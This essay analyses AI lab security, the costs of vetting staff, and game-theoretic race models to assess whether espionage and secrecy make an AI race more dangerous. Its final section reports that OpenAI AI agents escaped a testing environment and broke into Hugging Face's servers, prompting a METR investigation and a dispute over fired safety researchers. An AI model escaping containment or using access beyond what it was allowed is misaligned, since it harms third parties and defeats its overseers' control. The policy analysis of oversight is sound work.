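AI companies began with very little protection. In 2022, Jeffrey Ladish and Lennart Heim argued on the EA Forum that people worried about AI should pay more attention to information security, and raised the problem of protecting AI companies from states. Ladish (2024), in *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, recalls that Anthropic's security team had two part-time members at the time. In 2024, Aschenbrenner complained in *Lock Down the Labs*, a chapter of his *Situational Awareness* series, that companies compared their security with that of "random tech startups" when they should have compared it with that of national defence projects.

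*Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the research organisation RAND, defines five levels of security by the attackers a company could probably stop. Level one is enough against amateurs, level three against criminal syndicates and insiders, and level five against the most capable states when they make a theft their top priority. An insider working for such a state is more dangerous than one acting alone, so a company at level three could stop an insider like Ding and still lose its model to a recruited spy.

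Anthropic drew a similar line in May 2025, when it introduced stricter safeguards. These required two people to approve access to model weights and limited how much data could leave the systems that hold them. But Anthropic had just revised its policy so that the standard excluded what it called sophisticated insiders, people who have lasting access to systems that process the weights or can request more access. They are the people best placed to steal a model and the nearest equivalents of Fuchs and Hall.

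Such measures also protect weights better than ideas. A limit on outgoing data makes an enormous file slower to copy, but 14,000 pages of notes would easily fit within it. To protect methods, a company has to restrict who learns about them, and researchers who cannot discuss their work with colleagues will probably progress more slowly.

### What vetting costs

A company could instead try to keep likely spies out, but Assadi warns that this can backfire. Assadi's example is Qian Xuesen, a Chinese-born engineer who had worked on American rockets. Assadi writes that the United States deported Qian over unproven allegations of spying. The formal ground was Communist Party membership, which Qian denied, and the government kept him from leaving for about five years before letting him go in 1955. He went on to build missiles for China, which gained his tacit knowledge because the United States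 had forced him out.

People still remember Qian. When one of Ding's employees compared their situation to the hardships of Qian's return, Ding replied that they should drop the subject. A more recent example of American suspicion of Chinese scientists is the China Initiative, under which the Justice Department brought a series of mostly unsuccessful cases against academics of Chinese origin. The Biden administration ended the programme in 2022.

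Even a fair and accurate screening process would reject many honest people, because spies are so rare. Suppose ten of a project's 10,000 employees are spies, a slightly higher share than in the Manhattan Project. If vetting catches nine of the ten and wrongly flags one honest employee in twenty, it flags about 500 honest people, or 55 for every spy it catches. Nationality would be a far cruder test, since most people of any nationality are not spies.

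Assadi worries most that if only the projects that care about safety run background checks, careless competitors can hire the people they reject. The harm depends on how many good researchers fail the checks and how hard they are to replace. Companies can reduce it with rules that apply to everyone, such as two-person approval, which do not require judging anyone's loyalty. A government could also make every company run the same checks, so that careless companies gained no advantage at home. Researchers who failed the checks could still take their skills abroad, as Qian did.

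## Whether espionage and secrecy make an AI race more dangerous

Vetting and secrecy are worth their drawbacks only if the spying they prevent would do serious harm. Assadi thinks it would, and he relies mainly on the model in *Racing to the Precipice* by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013). In it, several teams race to build the first powerful AI, and each can go faster by taking fewer precautions.

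### How a smaller lead raises the risk

Each team in the model has a fixed capability and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is its capability minus *s*, and the team with the highest score builds the first AI. That AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*. Here *e* is the enmity between teams, which ranges from 0 (a team doesn't mind if a rival wins) to 1 (a rival's success is as bad as a disaster).

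Suppose every team knows every other team's capability and the leader is ahead by Δ. To overtake a leader with safety level *s*, the runner-up must lower its safety to just under *s* − Δ, so it expects a payoff of about *s* − Δ. If it lets the leader win, it expects *s*(1 − *e*). The runner-up gains nothing by overtaking if *s* − Δ is at most *s*(1 − *e*), which is true when *s* is at most Δ/*e*. The leader can therefore choose a safety level of Δ/*e*, or of 1 if Δ is larger than *e*, and the chance of disaster is 1 minus that level.

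With a lead of 0.4 and enmity of 0.5, the leader's safety level is 0.8 and the chance of disaster is 20%. If spies help the runner-up cut the lead to 0.3, the chance doubles to 40%. If enmity also rises to 0.6, it reaches 50%. These numbers are illustrative, since nobody can measure a real lead or enmity on such a scale, but they illustrate most of Assadi's case against espionage. He adds that spying can do little to extend a leader's lead, unless the leader is behind in some particular area.

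Spying raises enmity only if somebody discovers it, so catching spies has a downside too. If the leader catches the spy before any secrets get out, the lead stays at 0.4 but enmity rises to 0.6, and the chance of disaster is 33%. That is lower than the 40% that follows an undetected theft but higher than the 20% without any spying.

Assadi also expects spies to increase what projects know about each other, which he considers a further danger. Armstrong and colleagues' formulas only partly support this. For two teams with enmity of 1 and capabilities spread evenly between 0 and 2, the average chance of disaster is 42% if all capabilities are public and 33% if each team knows only its own. But with enmity of 0.5 and capabilities between 0 and 0.5, which makes cutting corners matter more than skill, public knowledge is safer, with a 67% chance of disaster compared with 78% when each team knows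 only its own capability.

### When catching up makes a race safer

The runner-up in this model never gambles, because the leader always sets its precautions just low enough to make gambling pointless. The laggard sometimes gambles in *Safety Not Guaranteed* by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), where two states decide whether to deploy a technology before they have learned how to limit its risks. If the rivals are only moderately hostile, or the laggard is not very capable, the laggard does not deploy the risky technology unless it catches up. If they are very hostile and the laggard is closer to the leader in capability, it will cut corners on safety for a chance of winning. In that case, the shared risk falls if the laggard catches up.

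Summaries of this result differ. Assadi, who saw a pre-release version of the paper, writes that the danger comes from a hostile laggard that is far behind. Hatz mentions the particular dangers of closely matched competitors. The paper's abstract places the competitor that gambles between these two positions, close enough to have a chance of winning but too far behind to win safely.

Espionage can therefore raise or lower the risk. A weak but hostile state becomes more likely to gamble if it steals enough to come within reach of the leader, while a strong one becomes less likely to gamble if it steals enough to catch up. Assadi grants that narrower gaps might sometimes reduce risk but thinks the added hostility would outweigh this. He doesn't estimate either effect. A better reason for his conclusion is that theft seldom closes the whole gap. A thief who copies methods or a finished model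 still lacks the victim's chips, so it will often end up just behind the leader, where a hostile state is most dangerous.

People also seem to take more risks when they are behind. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants who were behind in a simplified race were more likely to choose unsafe development. They also responded to their opponent's earlier choices, so one player's recklessness could encourage the other's. A game is weak evidence about governments or large companies, but the result is consistent with Stafford, Trager and Dafoe's view that a laggard's position affects its caution.

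Spying may also weaken the leader's bargaining position. *The IAEA Solution*, by Stafford and Trager, describes a pact in which the laggard gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. A laggard that can steal those discoveries has less reason to accept the pact.

Both race models also leave out part of the harm from a stolen AI model. In *Racing to the Precipice*, only the winner can cause a disaster. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) relax that assumption in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* and find that a race is more dangerous when the eventual loser's conduct has more effect on safety. A careless thief running a copy of the leader's model is a loser whose conduct affects safety, and the leader's precautions do not restrain the thief.

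### Secret techniques and known achievements

A reader of the LessWrong copy of *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* argued that it is contradictory to want both a leader confident in its lead and effective secrecy, because a large lead encourages safety only if the leader knows about it. The reader argued that without spies, a project would have to assume that its rivals were at least as far along and would spend as little on safety as it could justify.

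The model of Armstrong and colleagues supports the first half of this. When each of two teams knows only its own capability *x*, it sets its safety at *x*/(1 + *e*), up to a maximum of 1, regardless of its rival's capability. A theft that the leader doesn't notice would therefore shrink the lead without changing the leader's precautions.

Assadi accepted that close races are riskier in this model only when projects know how they compare, but he argued that a project's techniques can be secret while its achievements are known. The Manhattan Project hid both, but rival AI projects could know roughly how capable each other's systems were without knowing how to build them. Spying would then shrink the leader's lead without improving the leader's knowledge of it.

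This distinction fits today's AI companies fairly well, because they keep many of their methods secret while selling models that anyone can test. It also raises the question of whether rivals should know each other's achievements at all. Emery-Xu and colleagues study this by adding luck to the race. If two states' performance levels, meaning capability minus safety, are *k*₁ and *k*₂, the first wins with probability 1/(1 + exp(−*m*(*k*₁ − *k*₂))). A larger *m* makes a small advantage more decisive. An advantage of 0.1 gives a 52% chance of winning when *m* is 1 and a 99% chance when *m* is 50.

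When capabilities are public, states that learn they are far apart compete less, while states that learn they are close drop their precautions to win. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that making capabilities public is more dangerous than keeping them private only when decisiveness is high, which they expect when a new technology is a further version of an existing one. The scaling hypothesis describes this kind of progress, so if it is true, there may be fewer crucial ideas to steal but more danger in knowing that a rival is close.

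The atomic bomb project shows that mistaken beliefs about a rival can motivate work on a weapon. Emery-Xu and colleagues quote Albert Einstein's later remark that he would have done nothing for the bomb had he known the Germans would fail to build one. Better intelligence might have removed that motive early on, but it did little once the project was under way. American investigators found in late 1944 that the Germans were far behind, and the work at Los Alamos continued.

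### Making disclosure credible

In these information models, each side chooses its precautions once. Rivals who can observe and respond to each other over time have another reason to want openness. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can change speed at any time while safety research advances at a steady rate *g*, measured as a share of the firms' top speed. Disaster becomes possible once the more advanced firm gets ahead of safety research. If the risk is low, both firms race, and if it is high enough, they can both hold back without outside enforcement. At intermediate levels of risk, each firm may hold back because it expects that if it raced, the other would race too as soon as it noticed.

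Secrecy weakens that threat. If a firm can hide its internal progress for a time *L*, it can race undetected and gain a lasting lead of *L*(1 − *g*). If safety research advances at half the firms' top speed and *L* is six months, a firm that cheats gains the equivalent of three months' work at full speed. In the middle range of risk, the firms can sustain restraint only if *L* is short enough. Fudenberg and Koh assume the firms seek only profit, but they think the results might also apply to competition between the United States and China.

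The LessWrong critic responded to Assadi's distinction by asking how anyone could arrange honest and credible disclosure of achievements. A company's own word is not enough, because it may want to impress investors or lull a competitor. Fudenberg and Koh suggest having an evaluator such as METR work inside the company and track its unreleased models. Rivals who trust the evaluator could then learn about the company's achievements without learning its techniques.

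Espionage can also stabilise a race, by letting rivals check on each other without permission. In the arms control treaties of the 1970s, the United States and the Soviet Union promised not to interfere with each other's spy satellites, because each needed them to check that the other was complying. Assadi's argument does not allow for this. But nobody can learn to build a missile from a photograph of a silo, whereas a spy who can see an AI company's unreleased models can probably also see how it makes them, so an invited evaluator is a much safer source than a spy.

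### Sabotage, war and enmity

The same critic objected that such models leave out most of what rivals can do. A state that believed in an existential threat and suspected that another was far ahead might start a war, even a nuclear one. Companies might try commercial dirty tricks or lobby governments to restrict a competitor, and parties outside the race might intervene. The critic concluded that a model missing even one important move could fail catastrophically. Another reader answered that such scepticism, applied consistently, would rule out any guess about the future. The critic replied that the objection was to relying on game theory alone.

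Adding the missing moves can reverse Assadi's result. In the earlier example, a lead of 0.4 gave a 20% chance of disaster and a lead of 0.3 gave 40%. If the larger lead also brings a 30% chance that the laggard starts a catastrophic war, and the smaller one brings none, the total risk with the larger lead is 1 − 0.8 × 0.7, or 44%. Spying that narrows the lead to 0.3 then makes everyone slightly safer. The 30% is invented, but the possibility is not far-fetched. Hatz describes a proposal by Hendrycks and colleagues in which states deter each other from seeking dominance through AI by being able to attack each other's AI infrastructure. Assadi called the objection interesting and left open whether it was correct.

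The critic also doubted that spying makes rivals much more hostile. Even allies spy on each other, and governments' protests are largely ritual. In the critic's view, serious hostility would come from wanting to own the results, or from believing that an AI aligned with the other side would be worse than a random one. Assadi agreed that governments hardly react to spies they had already assumed were there, but he thought an unsuspected spy in an especially sensitive post was different.

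Assadi's historical evidence is the exposure of Alan Nunn May in 1946. Citing Zaidi and Dafoe, he says it may have made international control of nuclear weapons less likely. The United States proposed such control that year in the Baruch Plan. Hatz recounts that support for the plan faded because of growing Cold War tension, concerns about sovereignty, excessive secrecy and domestic politics, and that the Soviet Union saw it as an attempt to preserve American dominance. May's exposure probably added to the distrust, but the plan had enough other problems to fail without it. Assadi is likely right that discovered spying increases enmity, but the size of the increase is less certain, and his judgement that enmity outweighs any benefit of a closer race depends on it.

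### What secrecy costs

People worried about existential risk often favour secrecy, and Assadi traces this partly to a 2016 article by Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg on the "unilateralist's curse". When any member of a group can act alone, the most optimistic member decides for everyone. If ten laboratories know a dangerous method, and each has an independent 10% chance of wrongly judging it safe to publish, the chance that at least one publishes is 65%. The three recommend that each member give weight to the group's view, which here means keeping quiet. Assadi points out that they offer this as one reason among others, which stronger reasons can override. The argument also concerns decisions to publish, and doesn't support hiding a project's existence or its accidents.

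Assadi quotes an argument against secrecy from Wellerstein, who warns that controls "don't go away fast" once introduced and may not stop a technology from spreading. Wellerstein would consider secrecy for information that others are unlikely to discover independently, that could do much more harm than good, and that its owners can effectively control. Model weights come closer to meeting these conditions than methods do, since nobody arrives at another company's weights through independent research. Rivals often rediscover methods, and employees carry them in their heads.

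Secrecy about methods may therefore gain only a little time. In work that Hatz reviews, Katja Grace finds that the physicist Leó Szilárd had limited or ambiguous success in persuading colleagues to keep quiet about nuclear fission before the bomb project began. Ord's warning about leaks also matters for the race models. A project that is 12 months ahead may plan to spend the last six of those months on safety. If leaks give its rivals nine months of progress, its lead shrinks to three months, which is too short for the planned safety work.

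Assadi's most serious criticism of secrecy is that it could make misaligned AI systems harder to recognise. He starts from Paul Christiano's essay *What Failure Looks Like*, in which competition pushes developers to deploy systems whose goals they only partly understand, and those systems gradually gain power. Assadi argues that secrecy could also obstruct safety methods that depend on understanding how a model works internally.

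That last step does not follow as directly as he suggests. A neural network is hard to understand because of how training produces it, and publishing its weights would not change that. A company can study its own models in secret, with better access than any outsider would have. But secrecy prevents others from finding mistakes the company has missed or would rather not report, and prevents rivals from adopting its safety methods. It can also cause harm inside the company if the people studying a model's behaviour cannot learn how their colleagues trained it. Hatz cites Zaidi and Dafoe for a similar point, that secrecy can badly damage an organisation's deliberation and the trust necessary for cooperation.

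Assadi's nuclear example fits this narrower claim. He writes, citing Gentzel, that the United States built a large thermonuclear arsenal early in the Cold War without seriously studying the catastrophic risks of using it, and that secrecy may have contributed. The government had all the access it needed, but it may have lacked outsiders who knew enough to push for such a study.

The critic on LessWrong suggested abolishing secrecy, since without secrets there is nothing to spy on. Another reader objected that giving everything away would shrink the lead even more than spying does. In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, if the lead is zero and there is any enmity, teams take no precautions and disaster is certain. Openness in practice would be less drastic, because a project that published all its methods would still have its chips and staff. But the objection is a good reason to publish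 safety findings and achievements before techniques.

### Outside scrutiny in 2026

A dispute at OpenAI shows how hard it can be to protect secrets while allowing outside checks. Chan (2026) reported in the Associated Press article *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* that the company had dismissed Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. In July, OpenAI had revealed that some of its AI agents had escaped from a testing environment and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI brought in METR to investigate, and METR published a detailed report in late August.

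OpenAI said it dismissed the researchers over a "breach of trust", after an investigation found violations of clear policies on handling sensitive information. It denied that the dismissals were related to safety concerns or speaking out. Korbak said he was told he was dismissed for how he had communicated with METR, but he said that talking to METR was his job. According to a letter from the three researchers, Balesni was working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems open to monitoring, and had removed sensitive details from materials before sharing them. Balesni believes that OpenAI fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. In the letter, the researchers warned that communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

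The public evidence does not show which account is right. OpenAI has not said what information the researchers mishandled, and Chan reports no accusation that they passed secrets to a competitor. Even if OpenAI's account is accurate, the case shows a weakness in relying on evaluators. An evaluator inside a company needs employees to speak frankly, but they must judge what they may share under rules the company writes and enforces. If they fear dismissal for a misjudgement, they will share less, and rivals and the public will find the evaluator's report less credible.

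New state laws remove companies' discretion over some of these decisions. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers of the most advanced models to publish safety frameworks and to report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. It also protects whistleblowers. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, will also require developers to publish frameworks and to report incidents within 72 hours.

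These duties only roughly match Assadi's distinction between techniques and achievements. SB 53 lets companies redact trade secrets from what they publish, so it requires them to reveal little that a spy would want. They must also submit to the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally, but those summaries are not public. Neither law requires a company to tell its rivals how capable its unreleased models are, so the delay that Fudenberg and Koh identify as an obstacle to mutual restraint remains.
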